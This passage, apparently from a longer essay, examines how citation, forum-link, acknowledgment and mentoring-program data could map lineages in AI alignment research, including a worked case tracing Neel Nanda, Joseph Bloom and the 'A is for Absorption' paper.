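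Among papers that did more than mention the other field, about a third of ethics papers referring to safety were confrontational, compared with about 7% of safety papers referring to ethics. An arrow from ethics to safety is therefore more likely to represent an objection than an arrow from safety to ethics.

The study, however, measures whether papers address the other field's concerns, not where their methods came from. A paper that uses the other field's techniques purely as methodology gets an integration score of only 2, so an ethics researcher could build an entire project on a method from safety research and still be counted as disengaged. The 95.4% may therefore include papers that took methods from the other field, and adopting a method is one of the main ways a lineage continues.

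The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed outside disengagement, plus 100 random papers from inside it. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if persuaded, which raised the values to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher values are therefore not an independent check.

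The sample of 100 is also small for a group of more than 3,300. Even if every paper in the sample had been classified correctly, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 100 missed papers. Adding those would increase the number of papers outside disengagement, currently 163, by more than half but would barely change the main result.

### The most-linked posts on LessWrong

Links between forum posts work much like citations. LessWrong tracks links to a post from elsewhere on the site, called pingbacks. *2022 and all time posts by pingback count* ranks posts by total pingback karma, the combined karma (the score from readers' votes) of everything that links to them. A post linked from two posts with 50 and 150 karma would score 200, while one linked from ten posts with 10 karma each would score 100.

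The five highest-ranked posts from 2022 were:

1. *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*
2. *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*
3. *A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization, and the sharp left turn*
4. *Simulators*
5. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*

Nearly all of the top 100 posts are about AI. The first two are Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments that humanity is likely to fail at alignment, and people linked to them both to agree and to disagree. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano's reply to the first, is also in the top 100. So are *The shard theory of human values* and *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem*. A link from a rebuttal counts as much in the ranking as a link from a follow-up. As with papers, a rebuttal can still be a sign of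 influence, but a reader has to open the linking post to tell whether it is a rebuttal or a follow-up.

Self-links are a bigger problem. Nine of the top 100 posts are installments of Steven Byrnes's series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, and installments of a series usually link to one another. One commenter joked that their own posts would probably all disappear from the list without self-links. The list's author planned to add a column that excluded them, but defended the original measure, arguing that successful follow-up work is a useful signal about the post it builds on. That is reasonable for finding overlooked posts for LessWrong's annual review, which was the list's purpose, but not for tracing lineages, because a self-link shows only that a person continued their own work, not whether anyone else took it up.

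### PageRank and attention

A commenter on the LessWrong list suggested going further and computing "a kind of Page Rank" for posts. PageRank is the method that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. It gives a node a high score if nodes with high scores link to it:

PR(*i*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*j*) × *w*(*j*,*i*)/*w*(*j*)

*N* is the number of nodes, and the sum runs over every node *j* that links to *i*. The weight of the link from *j* to *i* is *w*(*j*,*i*), and *w*(*j*) is the total weight of all links from *j*. The constant *d* is usually 0.85. If a reader follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random node, a node's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run.

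In the four-paper example, the first paper cites nothing, so a reader who reaches it jumps to a random paper. PageRank falls in order of publication, with 43% for the first paper, 26% for the second, 18% for the third and 13% for the fourth. Citations lead back in time, so PageRank tends to favor old papers, which is another form of the students' problem with age.

Matt Brooks applied PageRank to people instead of papers, using posts and comments from the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024 and 2025. The forum covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI. Each comment created a link from the commenter to the post's author, so people scored highly if their posts drew comments from others whose own posts drew many comments. Brooks described the result as a ranking of attention.

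The top author was Toby Tremlett, whose job is to manage the forum's content. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety research, ranked 37th. Two prolific writers, Vasco Grilo and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, scored 8.9 and 6.2 times as high as Open Philanthropy. Tremlett's posts invite discussion, which would explain the top score, but few people would conclude that a forum manager has shaped the assumptions of more researchers than the organization that paid for much of their work.

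Comment links can even point the wrong way. If a mentor leaves several detailed comments on a fellow's first post, the links run from the mentor to the fellow and raise the fellow's score. Reversing every link wouldn't solve this, because students, critics and strangers also comment on mentors' posts.

Brooks also looked for "twins", people whose comments a language model placed close together because they were similar in style or subject. One pair was Matthew Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt, who both write about the moral status of AI systems. Grilo, with 1,134 comments, appeared in three of the five pairs on the published list. People who write a lot have more chances to resemble someone else. Resemblance also doesn't show that either person influenced the other.

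### What would a study of citation paths need?

The closest published study, by Cunningham and Greene (2024), covers the neighboring field of explainable AI. They built a citation network that grows over time and looked for clusters at each stage. They define a research area as a group of papers that share both references and later citing papers, and they follow how areas form, change and pass knowledge to one another. This approach would suit alignment because it studies how clusters change, whereas changes to CSET's map made its old clusters obsolete.

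A simpler option is to compare the number of citations between two areas with the number expected at random. Li and colleagues did this for five subfields of AI and found that knowledge didn't flow equally in both directions. Web and information retrieval research and language processing were one of the more closely linked pairs, but even between them, citations were sometimes only a little over half the number expected at random, because papers mostly cite their own subfield. The same calculation could show whether, for example, interpretability draws more on theoretical alignment work than the reverse. It would only measure the flow between topics, so identifying the people responsible would take further work.

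*A genealogy of AI safety* uses a different kind of evidence, a table of 323 documented events, such as the founding of an organization or the award of a grant, involving 129 actors and 18 research directions. The post also counts arXiv papers to track how active each direction is. It identifies a clear lineage in reward modeling from *Concrete Problems* in 2016 to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017. This is plausible, since Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei are authors of both papers, but a table of events can show only that one came before the other. A researcher could test the claim by checking whether the 2017 paper cites the earlier one, what it cites it for, and what else it drew on.

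Data for studying forum links is now easy to obtain. A public copy of LessWrong from May 2026 contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments, compared with the roughly 28,000 posts that Kirchner and colleagues collected in 2022. It includes each post's full text, from which a program could extract links, and records which comment replies to which. The posts have 6,581 authors, so a researcher could separate links to an author's own work from links to other people's, then sort the second group by function, as Jiang did for citations.

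The copy lists no author for 1,510 posts (3.3%), and it preserves each post as it stood in May 2026. A link added years after publication would therefore appear to be as old as the post, and a path through it could run backward in time. The copy also covers only half of the literature. Finding a path that runs from a forum post through an arXiv paper and back to the forum would require joining the two sets of links and matching usernames to authors' names.

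## What do acknowledgments and program credits add?

An adviser can choose a student's research question and comment on every draft without being listed as an author. A mentoring program can introduce the adviser and student and pay for the work without being listed as an author or cited. When a paper mentions such help, it is usually in the acknowledgments. Kusumegi and Sano (2022), in *Dataset of identified scholars mentioned in acknowledgement statements*, cite a 2002 study by Laudel in which about a third of collaborations were acknowledged and about half received neither acknowledgment nor authorship. That would leave about a sixth for co-authorship, so acknowledgments may reveal more collaboration than author lists do.

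### How the AI Safety Research Tracker assigns credit

The AI Safety Research Tracker, from July 2026, is a searchable database of 2,328 safety papers. A language model picked them out of the 55,794 papers accepted at the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* describes the search for the organizations behind these safety papers.

For this second pass, the creators compiled a list of safety organizations, mentoring programs and funders, and searched the front matter and acknowledgments in each paper's full text for those names. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a mere mention. It also chose each paper's primary organization, the one that had presumably led the work. About 600 papers had a verified link to an organization or funder on the list.

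The other 1,700 or so papers may still have had advisers. The list is selective, so a student whose supervisor works at an unlisted university would show no link. The share of papers with a link also fell, from about a third before 2026 to 16% (150 of 954) in 2026. The creators attribute this to growth among researchers outside the dedicated safety organizations, though a list that lacked newer organizations would produce a similar decline. If the creators are right, program records will cover a shrinking share of the people publishing safety research at these conferences.

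### Two rankings of the same papers

The tracker ranks organizations in two ways, and the leaders differ.

| Organization | Papers as primary organization | Papers with any affiliated author |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 48 | Not among the leaders |
| Mila, a research institute in Montreal | 46 | Not among the leaders |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | Not among the leaders | 74 |
| Anthropic | Not among the leaders | 51 |

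Suppose a MATS fellow leads a paper and lists a university as their affiliation, a DeepMind researcher is the last author, and the acknowledgments thank MATS. The paper counts toward MATS in the primary-organization ranking, because the creators treat a fellowship program as the host even when it appears only in the acknowledgments. It counts toward DeepMind in the affiliation ranking. A company can be the primary organization only if its researchers led the paper, which was true of 42 of DeepMind's 107 papers.

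The fellowship rule is useful for studying lineages because it finds training that affiliations would hide. The affiliation count adds the employers of possible mentors. The creators suggest that the companies' totals are high because their researchers often co-author and mentor work led by others. This is plausible, but the counts don't separate mentors from equal collaborators, or from former students who have since joined the company.

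Small changes in the counting could reorder the top three. The rule for choosing a primary organization was looser for nonprofits and universities than for companies, so Mila received some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. DeepMind and Anthropic did not receive similar papers, which would have raised their totals considerably. The creators also estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. Only six papers separate first place from third, so the missing affiliations could change the order.

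MATS's total is probably too low as well. The search covered only the affiliations on the first page and the first passage of acknowledgments, so it could miss a mentor's credit in an appendix. It also left out everything published outside these conferences, including most work on topics that barely appear at them. The commenter who urged the Columbia students to expand their canon said that MATS's own list had about 185 papers.

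Acknowledgments also show who funded the research. Open Philanthropy received credit in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Open Philanthropy came only 37th in Brooks's ranking of attention on the Effective Altruism Forum, so acknowledgments and forum attention give very different impressions of its importance. A funder can shape a field by choosing which questions to pay for, but an acknowledgment doesn't show whether the researchers changed their plans to win the grant or would have done the same work anyway.

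### What would a network of people look like?

The tracker links papers to organizations but does not record the people authors thank. Its creators propose adding preprints, forum posts and citation networks, but not personal acknowledgments. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a network showing which alignment researchers thank each other in their papers.

The four-paper example shows what acknowledgments could add. Suppose F, who once supervised M, and E, a colleague who comments on many drafts, are not listed as authors on any of the papers but appear in the acknowledgments. A 1 means the person appears in that paper's acknowledgments.

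| Paper | Authors | F | E | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | M, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | M, B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | M, A, C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | A, D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In *What 5,000 Acknowledgements Tell Us About Informal Collaboration in Financial Economics*, Rose and Georg (2021) draw an arrow from each person thanked in a paper to each of its authors. A paper with *k* authors gives each arrow a weight of 1/*k*, and weights between the same two people add up across papers. F's arrow to M therefore has a weight of 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.33.

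The author lists alone could not separate M from A. With acknowledgments added, M stands out because A and D thank M, while nobody thanks A. The arrows also form a chain from F to M to A, which in this case is a real line of mentors and students.

Other arrows are misleading. M's arrow to D is as strong as M's arrow to A, although M never mentored D. F and E each have arrows with a total weight of 3, so the adviser looks no more important than the helpful colleague. M has no arrow to B or C because M co-authored their papers, and people rarely thank their co-authors. A network of thanks can therefore miss the closest mentoring relationships and works best combined with author lists.

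Petrovich (2022), in *Acknowledgments-based networks for mapping the social structure of research fields*, derives two more networks from the same kind of table. Let *T* be the grid of ones and zeros, and *T*ᵀ the same grid with rows and columns exchanged. The product *TT*ᵀ gives, for each pair of papers, the number of people both papers thank. This is 2 for the second and third papers, which both thank F and E. *T*ᵀ*T* gives, for each pair of people, the number of papers that thank them both, which is 2 for F and E.

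Papers that thank the same people probably come from the same circle, so both networks could help identify informal groups in alignment. But their links have no direction, and a shared mention is weak evidence of a personal tie. Petrovich notes that people who often appear together in acknowledgments may have no contact with each other. In the example, F supervised M, but the network of people thanked together doesn't link them because no paper thanks both.

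### Turning names into nodes

Software has been able to extract acknowledgments from papers for two decades. In *Automatic acknowledgement indexing*, Councill, Giles and colleagues combined text patterns with a machine-learning classifier to do this for CiteSeer, a digital library of research papers. Working out which person a name refers to is harder than extracting the acknowledgment.

Kusumegi and Sano downloaded 428,189 papers from eight open-access journals. Of these, 329,480 had an acknowledgments section, and 203,428 named at least one person there. Their software extracted 847,086 names. In a hand-checked sample, it caught 94% of the names, and 98% of what it extracted were people. Its errors included mistaking the city of Ann Arbor for a person. Kusumegi and Sano also had to remove funding bodies and institutions with names such as Marie Curie.

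They then looked up each name in the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large bibliographic database. Where several researchers shared a name, they looked for one who had co-written a paper with any of the authors giving thanks, or whose work those authors cited in the same paper. They accepted a match only if exactly one candidate met the test. Of 400 matches that they could check, 98.5% were correct.

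The method achieves this accuracy by discarding most of the names. It identified 235,566 mentions, or 28% of those extracted. Many of the remaining people were probably not researchers, since authors also thank technicians and relatives. But the rule also excludes any adviser who never wrote with the authors and is not cited in the paper. Acknowledgments are most valuable for finding these people, because co-authorship and citation networks miss them too.

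The alignment field is small enough for a map-maker to check uncertain names by hand and compare them with program rosters. According to *Beyond funding*, Web of Science began indexing acknowledgments in 2008 with a special focus on funding information, so the map-maker would need to supplement existing databases with the full texts of preprints and forum posts.

A language model could also record why each person was thanked, much as the tracker's model separated affiliations from acknowledgments. In Kusumegi and Sano's data, the three researchers thanked in the most papers were Takaji Wakita (73), Shizuo Akira (51) and Bert Vogelstein (46). Most of those papers thanked Wakita and Vogelstein for data and Akira for mice. An alignment map that ignored reasons might make someone who shared a dataset look like the founder of a school of research.

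The ranking depends on the counting rule here too. When Kusumegi and Sano counted the authors who had thanked each person, instead of the papers, none of the top ten remained the same. Heather Thorne came first, with thanks from 1,350 authors. A paper with a hundred authors adds a hundred to the count for each person thanked in it, a problem that Rose and Georg's weights avoid.

### What thanks reveal in other fields

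Rose and Georg collected acknowledgments by hand from six finance journals for 1997 to 2011. They kept thanks for intellectual help and left out research assistants, editorial support and the journals' own recent editors. Of the 14,787 researchers in the data, 8,235 (56%) were thanked but never appeared as authors, so a co-authorship map of the same journals would leave them out. One of them was the Nobel laureate Lars Peter Hansen, who was thanked in more than 20 papers.

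In the acknowledgment network for 2009 to 2011, 96% of people belonged to the largest component, compared with 20% in the co-authorship network from the same papers. Much of this gap arises because the average paper thanked eight people but had two authors. As with the Columbia students' canon, a large component doesn't by itself show that a field is close-knit.

A forecasting test gives better evidence that acknowledgments contain new information. Rose and Georg tried to predict how much each researcher would publish over the next three years. Adding measures from the co-authorship network reduced the error of a basic forecast by 10%, adding measures from the acknowledgment network reduced it by 12.5%, and adding both reduced it by 15%. This does not show that the commenters caused the later success, because promising researchers may find it easier to get comments from well-connected people.

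In most pairs, the person thanked had been publishing longer than the author, as one would expect if older researchers were passing on knowledge. But peers also thank each other. In 62% of the 5,147 papers that Rose and Georg could check for mutual thanks, at least one person thanked had also thanked one of the authors in a paper of their own. Someone mapping mentorship could exclude mutual thanks or require a gap in experience, though this would remove some students who later advised their teachers.

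Acknowledgments can also reproduce a field's biases. Rose and Georg found that women were thanked in about 19% fewer papers than men with similar experience and publication records. They could not tell whether authors asked women for comments less often, women offered fewer comments, or authors failed to credit them. If alignment has a similar gap, a map based on acknowledgments would understate women's influence.

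Acknowledgments are especially useful where people publish alone. Petrovich, Fazzini and Gandolfi (2025), in *Mapping the Social Structure of Philosophy of Science Through Large-Scale Acknowledgments Analysis*, found that the average acknowledgment named 5.3 people, while the average article had only 1.3 authors. People who were often thanked together clustered by topic, such as the philosophy of a particular science, and by method, such as formal or historical analysis. Theoretical alignment posts usually have one author or a small team, which makes them more like this literature than like large lab papers, so they may be the best place to start using acknowledgments.

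Conference papers would probably produce a sparser network. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Acknowledgement Texts in Web of Science* (2022), computer science papers named an average of 3.4 people in their acknowledgments, compared with 9.0 in economics and 9.6 in oceanography.

### Do people thank those who helped them?

The main objection to this kind of evidence is that authors may thank people for strategic reasons. Rose and Georg discuss two such reasons. An author might thank a harsh critic who has never seen the paper, hoping the editor will then choose a different referee, or might list famous names to make the work look better. In either case, the network would contain arrows from people who contributed nothing.

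Rose and Georg reply that inventing help is risky, because the person named may find out. They also report that in half of the papers, authors thanked someone who was not thanked in any other paper in the data, and that most authors listed names alphabetically instead of putting the famous ones first. This makes it unlikely that all thanks are strategic, but an author can easily add one famous name to an alphabetical list of real helpers.

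Their stronger evidence is that the number of thanks a researcher received correlated only weakly with their citation record, at most about 0.4. Petrovich reports that a 2004 study of computer science by Giles and Councill also found little relation between thanks and citations. If authors mainly wanted to borrow prestige, we would expect them to favor highly cited people more strongly.

Prestige also comes from sources other than citations. In philosophy of science, Petrovich and colleagues found that the top 10% of people thanked received nearly half of all mentions, and that awards and leadership roles in professional associations were among the best predictors of being thanked often. Many of the most-thanked people in finance were journal editors, even though Rose and Georg had excluded thanks to a journal's recent editors in that journal's own papers. Editors may give good advice, but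 authors also have reasons to please them. In alignment, the same concern would apply to people who decide on grants, fellowships and jobs.

The referee strategy is less of a concern in alignment. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS ask authors to leave acknowledgments out of the version reviewers see, and forum posts have no referees. Authors still have a reason to impress readers, perhaps a stronger one on a forum, where a respected name can persuade people to read a long post.

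Petrovich suggests treating acknowledgments as public signals of where authors stand in their field, whatever their private motives. By thanking certain people, authors show which intellectual circle they belong to or would like to join. These signals are useful for mapping schools of thought, but they weaken the case for reading each link in an acknowledgment network as influence, because a newcomer can thank someone to show allegiance without having learned anything from them.

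Authors may also thank people out of politeness, including everyone who replied to an email, even if their comments changed nothing. Other authors forget to thank people who helped a great deal. *Attribution of credit in acknowledgements* describes thanks as voluntary and governed by largely unwritten norms, so two equally grateful authors may thank very different numbers of people. A missing name is therefore poor evidence that someone had no influence.

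These objections weaken rankings of the most-thanked people more than they weaken claims about particular pairs. A statement that someone suggested the question or supervised the project is specific, and the people involved can dispute it. If a program's roster also names that person as the mentor, politeness or name-dropping becomes an unlikely explanation for the acknowledgment. A list of twenty names that doesn't say what each person did supports a much weaker claim, however often the same names recur.

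## Can a network tell who mentored whom?

Computer scientists have built algorithms that infer a researcher's adviser from publication dates and paper counts. The algorithms are usually right for doctoral students in computer science, but they rely on assumptions about how doctoral training works, and most of those assumptions don't hold in alignment. Program rosters are a better source, although someone first has to match them to papers.

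### Guessing the adviser from publication records

Wang, Han and colleagues (2010) developed an influential early algorithm in *Mining advisor-advisee relationships from research publication networks* and applied it to a computer science bibliography. They assumed that an adviser has been publishing for longer than the student, and that a person who has begun to advise others never has an adviser again.

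The first stage looks at each of a student's co-authors separately. It drops those who started publishing later than the student and compares the remaining records year by year, using two measures:

correlation = ½ (*c*/*s* + *c*/*p*)

imbalance = (*p* − *s*) / (*p* + *s* − *c*)

Here *s* is the number of papers by the student so far, *p* the number by the possible adviser, and *c* the number they wrote together. The correlation is high when each appears on much of the other's work. The imbalance is positive when the possible adviser has written more.

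Suppose a student has four papers, all written with a professor who has 20. The student and professor have a correlation of 0.6 and an imbalance of 0.8. The student wrote three of the four papers with a classmate as well, who has five papers in total, so their correlation is 0.68 and their imbalance is 0.17. The classmate has the higher correlation, so only the imbalance points to the professor. Averaging the two measures gives 0.70 for the professor and 0.42 for the classmate.

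Further rules can remove a co-author who has fewer papers than the student, who wrote with the student in only one year, or who had been publishing for less than two years when they first wrote together. The algorithm dates the start of advising to the first joint paper and estimates the end from when the correlation falls.

The second stage makes the guesses consistent with each other. It uses a factor graph, which breaks one large probability into small pieces, each involving only a few people. The unknown for each person is their adviser, who may not be in the data. The probability of a full set of guesses is the product of the individual scores, or zero if anyone in it starts advising before their own training ends.

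For example, suppose Sara scores 0.6 as Ravi's adviser, with an advising period that ends in 2005, and Tom scores 0.4, with a period that ends in 2002. Ravi scores 0.9 as Uma's adviser, with a period that starts in 2004, and someone else scores 0.1. Ravi can't have been advising Uma in 2004 if Sara was advising him until 2005. If Sara advised Ravi, someone else must have advised Uma, for a product of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. If Tom advised Ravi, Ravi can have advised Uma, for a product of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The algorithm therefore picks Tom, despite Sara's higher score. A real bibliography has too many combinations to check one by one, so the program passes probabilities between connected people instead.

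Wang, Han and colleagues checked the results against known adviser-student pairs from researchers' home pages and from genealogy projects for mathematics and AI. Accuracy was between 80% and 90%, which is good for such simple data, but people whose advisers appear in these sources may be easier to classify than others.

### Learning from known pairs

Later methods learn to identify advisers from examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Shifu*, trained a neural network on 3,423 adviser-student pairs in computer science from sixteen well-known universities. For each pair of co-authors, the network receives their academic ages (years since first publication) when they began to collaborate, how much each had published by then, how often and for how long they wrote together, and how often they were the first two authors. It also receives a measure of their similarity for each of the student's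 first eight years.

Shifu identified advisers with 94.1% precision (the share of its answers that were correct) and found 92.3% of the real ones. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, came within five percentage points of that precision, and the 2010 algorithm came within about three. The dates and counts therefore contain most of the information, and the choice of model matters less.

Precision also depends on how many wrong candidates the test contains, which the Shifu paper doesn't report. If the test had one wrong candidate for each real adviser, the reported figures imply that Shifu accepted about 6% of the wrong ones. For students with one adviser and nine other co-authors, the same error rate would lower precision to 64%, or about one false adviser for every two real ones.

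Shifu also had trouble identifying advisers with an academic age below five, but Wang, Liu and colleagues thought this was a minor problem because few advisers in their data were that young. It did badly with only the student's first year of publications, and much better with six years.

They then applied Shifu to the whole DBLP computer science bibliography and inferred 1,111,513 pairs. *Understanding the Advisor-advisee Relationship via Scholarly Data Analysis* (2020) uses the same technique with a stricter filter, keeping only researchers with at least five papers and a publishing career of at least ten years, which leaves 810,469 pairs. MATS began in late 2021, so this filter would exclude everyone who first published through it.

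Zhao, Liu and colleagues present a more recent model in *Identifying advisor-advisee relationships from co-author networks via a novel deep model*. It uses a recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, to account for how relationships change over time. They also tested it on DBLP. A better model of time could help with a student who changes advisers, but it can't identify a mentor who never co-authored a paper with the student.

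### Do the assumptions hold in alignment?

Shifu assumes that each student has a single adviser, which is often wrong for people who train through programs. MATS reports that Thomas Larsen worked with John Wentworth in summer 2022 and Nate Soares the following winter. Naci Cankaya had one mentor at SPAR and another at MATS. An algorithm that has to pick one person would omit a real mentor in both cases.

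**Advisers are senior.** Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, did a PhD and independent alignment research and took part in MATS under Evan Hubinger. Fellows with a background like this may have published as much as their mentors. If they have published more, the imbalance is negative and the 2010 rules can remove the mentor before the factor graph is built.

The rule against one-year collaborations assumes that advising lasts for years. A ten-week mentored project may produce only one joint paper, which would appear as a one-year collaboration and be removed. Dropping the rule would also include every pair of co-authors from a brief project between equals.

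Some fellows stay for an extension, but a longer stay doesn't necessarily mean more mentoring. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that, compared with the main program, mentors were less engaged during the extension and research managers, who help fellows plan and finish projects, were more helpful. An algorithm that uses the length of a collaboration to identify mentors would treat the extra months as stronger evidence of mentorship.

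The 2010 algorithm requires a person's time as an advisee to end in an earlier year than their time as an advisor begins. Joseph Bloom was a MATS fellow in winter 2023–24, and by September 2024 a team he had supervised in another program had released a paper. Publication years alone would put both relationships in 2024, so the algorithm could accept at most one of them.

**Author order is informative.** Shifu counts how often two people are the first two authors, but alignment teams order their names in several ways. Hubinger was the lead author of a paper with his fellow Johannes Treutlein, while Bloom was the last author of his team's paper. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors at MATS, reports in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that all recent scholars published as co-first authors. At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) marked five of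 their 24 authors as core contributors and added a statement of who did what. The core-contributor mark shows who did much of the work, but not who supervised it.

**A mentor may have several students.** The algorithms allow this, but it makes the mentor hard to tell apart from the rest of the team. In summer 2024, MATS had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors. Scholars who share a mentor may write every paper together, so they correlate more strongly with one another than with a mentor who also publishes elsewhere. Seniority usually identifies the mentor in a university laboratory, but it is a weaker clue when the mentor has been publishing for only a few years.

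Inference algorithms may still work well for the many alignment researchers who did ordinary doctorates. To test an algorithm on mentoring programs, someone could withhold the mentors' names from a program's roster and check how often the algorithm finds them among each fellow's co-authors. The algorithm would need to do better than always choosing the last author.

### Joining rosters to papers

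A map-maker starts with a roster, finds papers the mentee published after the program began, checks their affiliations and acknowledgments for the program's name, and looks for a statement of what the mentor did. The mentoring edge should come from the roster or the statement, never from joint authorship alone, because a mentee may publish several papers during a program and the official mentor may have worked on only one.

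The first difficulty is matching names. ML Anthology lists eight publications under *Bloom, Joseph Isaac*, a longer name than the one MATS uses. The page for SAE Lens, a software library that Bloom helps maintain, misspells his co-maintainer David Chanin as "Channin".

MATS has already done part of the work by linking its fellows to papers. For *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, it identifies Joseph Miller as the fellow but lists all 29 authors together. Treating every other author as a mentor would give Miller 28 mentors. On another paper, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, the fellow is Joshua Engels and the last two authors are Max Tegmark and Neel Nanda. Either could plausibly have mentored him, so the author list needs to be checked against a record of who led each MATS stream.

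Some lists, such as *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, include supervisors but not their students. This one has 59 entries, arranged by research area. Someone mapping lineages could use it to narrow down possible advisers, though this would favor professors over mentors outside universities.

### From Nanda to Bloom to "A is for Absorption"

Bloom's case shows how much a join can recover. According to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, Nanda mentored Bloom in the program's fifth cohort. Bloom later mentored in London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs. Teams of four there write a paper with a supervisor, according to *Apply to LASR Labs*.

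During MATS, Bloom worked on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. In February 2024 he released a set of them with the post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, which credits mentorship from Nanda and Arthur Conmy. A second post, *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, credits the two for "support". The MATS biography mentions only Nanda.

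The LASR team then studied a flaw in these tools. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that a feature could appear to detect words beginning with "s" but fail to respond to "short" because a more specific feature for "short" had absorbed its role. The paper has four equal first authors, followed by Satvik Golechha and then Bloom. Its acknowledgments are one sentence naming the LASR program, but the forum post about the paper states that Bloom supervised the team.

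| Link | Author lists | Acknowledgments and credit lines | MATS biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda mentored Bloom | Joint works, no roles given | Yes, in a forum post | Yes |
| Conmy mentored Bloom | Joint works, no roles given | Yes, in the same post | No |
| Bloom supervised the four first authors | Joint paper, no roles given | Yes, in a forum post but not in the paper | Yes, but without the four names |
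| LASR hosted the project | Yes, as an affiliation | Yes | Yes |
| Bloom worked with Golechha | Joint paper | No role given | No |

The author lists include everyone in the chain but don't show who mentored whom. Conmy's role appears only in the credit lines. Everything in the table appears in at least one source besides the roster, but only because the table includes forum posts. Without those posts, the biography would be the only one of these sources to state that Nanda mentored Bloom or that Bloom mentored the LASR project.

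The absorption paper adds 15 edges of equal weight to a co-authorship network. Four join Bloom to the first authors and represent known supervision, six join the first authors to one another, and five involve Golechha, whose role is not stated.

Bloom's ties to Nanda are also hard to interpret from author lists. The two wrote at least three works together, with five, six and 29 authors. Newman's weight, which divides each author's time on a work equally among their co-authors, gives Nanda a total of 0.49. Conmy, the other mentor, was an author of two of the three and scores 0.29. Robert Krzyzanowski, another MATS alumnus, scores 0.25 from a single paper. The highest score belongs to a mentor, but Conmy's and Krzyzanowski's scores are too close to show that only Conmy was a mentor. One of the three works is a forum post, and without it Nanda and Conmy tie.

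#### Did the ideas follow the same path?

The roster and the forum posts show that Nanda mentored Bloom and that Bloom mentored the LASR team. Whether these relationships also form an intellectual lineage depends on what each mentor contributed to the research of those they mentored.

The evidence is better for the second step. In his February post, Bloom suggested studying features that occur together and looking for features whose usual summaries are misleading. He also named finding flaws in sparse autoencoders as one of two directions that excited him. Seven months later, the LASR paper described a misleading feature and traced the problem to features that occur together. Bloom probably shaped the question, but the paper doesn't identify who proposed it, and the team could have reached it from other work.

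The evidence that Nanda shaped the paper is weaker. Chanin and colleagues found relevant features with a method from a paper that Nanda co-wrote, and they used a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Nanda helped create. But anyone could have used these without knowing Nanda or Bloom. The first-letter task probably came from Bloom and Matthew Watkins's 2023 work on how language models represent letters, which Nanda did not co-write.

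Influence can also continue after a program ends. Bloom and Chanin now maintain SAE Lens together, and the absorption paper already cited the library under both their names, which is evidence that the supervisor and a former team member became collaborators. Labeling their tie "mentored" with no dates would hide that change, so each edge in the map should have dates.

### Where rosters go wrong

The easiest rosters to find are partly advertisements. MATS publishes biographies of selected alumni, and *Apply to LASR Labs* highlights past participants who went to the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenAI. Such pages are less likely to feature people who left research, so a map based on them would make mentors look more successful than they were and miss some lineages that ended early.

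Programs also have to decide who counts as a mentee. Nanda's stream begins with an exploration phase, and most participants don't reach the research phase. Some people publish work from the exploration phase. For example, *Case Studies in Reverse-Engineering Sparse Autoencoder* came from a research sprint in Nanda's stream in winter 2023–24. Listing only people who completed the research phase could leave out its authors, while listing everyone would treat a short course as equal to months of supervision.

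Informal help is even harder to capture. In his February post, Bloom acknowledges Nanda and Conmy, and also credits advice from Anthropic and community members with making his training runs much faster. His forum profile also lists ARENA, an earlier training program that his MATS biography omits. An official mentor is therefore only one of several possible influences, and the roster can't show whether that mentor was the most important.

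Even the dates can be wrong. Bloom's MATS page lists him in the fifth cohort, which ran in winter 2023–24, but it also describes the summer 2024 cohort. A script that took his cohort from this description would record him as a MATS fellow while he was supervising at LASR. Comparing the page with his February 2024 post would catch the error.

Rosters rarely indicate how much a mentor contributed. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, which covers Bloom's cohort, scholars rated mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, but only 38% called it the most valuable part of the program. The other 62% could still have learned a great deal from their mentors. To trace a lineage, a program could ask both mentor and scholar what changed because of the mentor's advice, who proposed the question and who chose the method. Their answers might disagree, but they would provide evidence about the mentor's contribution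 that the two names alone don't.

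## What do mentor-mentee clusters reveal?

When a map-maker matches a program's roster to a set of papers, a busy mentor appears as a hub linked to many newcomers. Most of these links come from a single short project, and few of the newcomers go on to write with each other outside the program. Suppose a mentor writes a separate paper with each of ten fellows. The shortest paths between all 45 pairs of fellows run through the mentor, giving the mentor a betweenness of 45. If the fellows work in pairs instead, five of those pairs are linked directly and the mentor's score falls to 40. Groups this small are realistic, since Filan reports in *MATS mentor selection* that the median scholar in one MATS cohort shared a mentor with only one other scholar.

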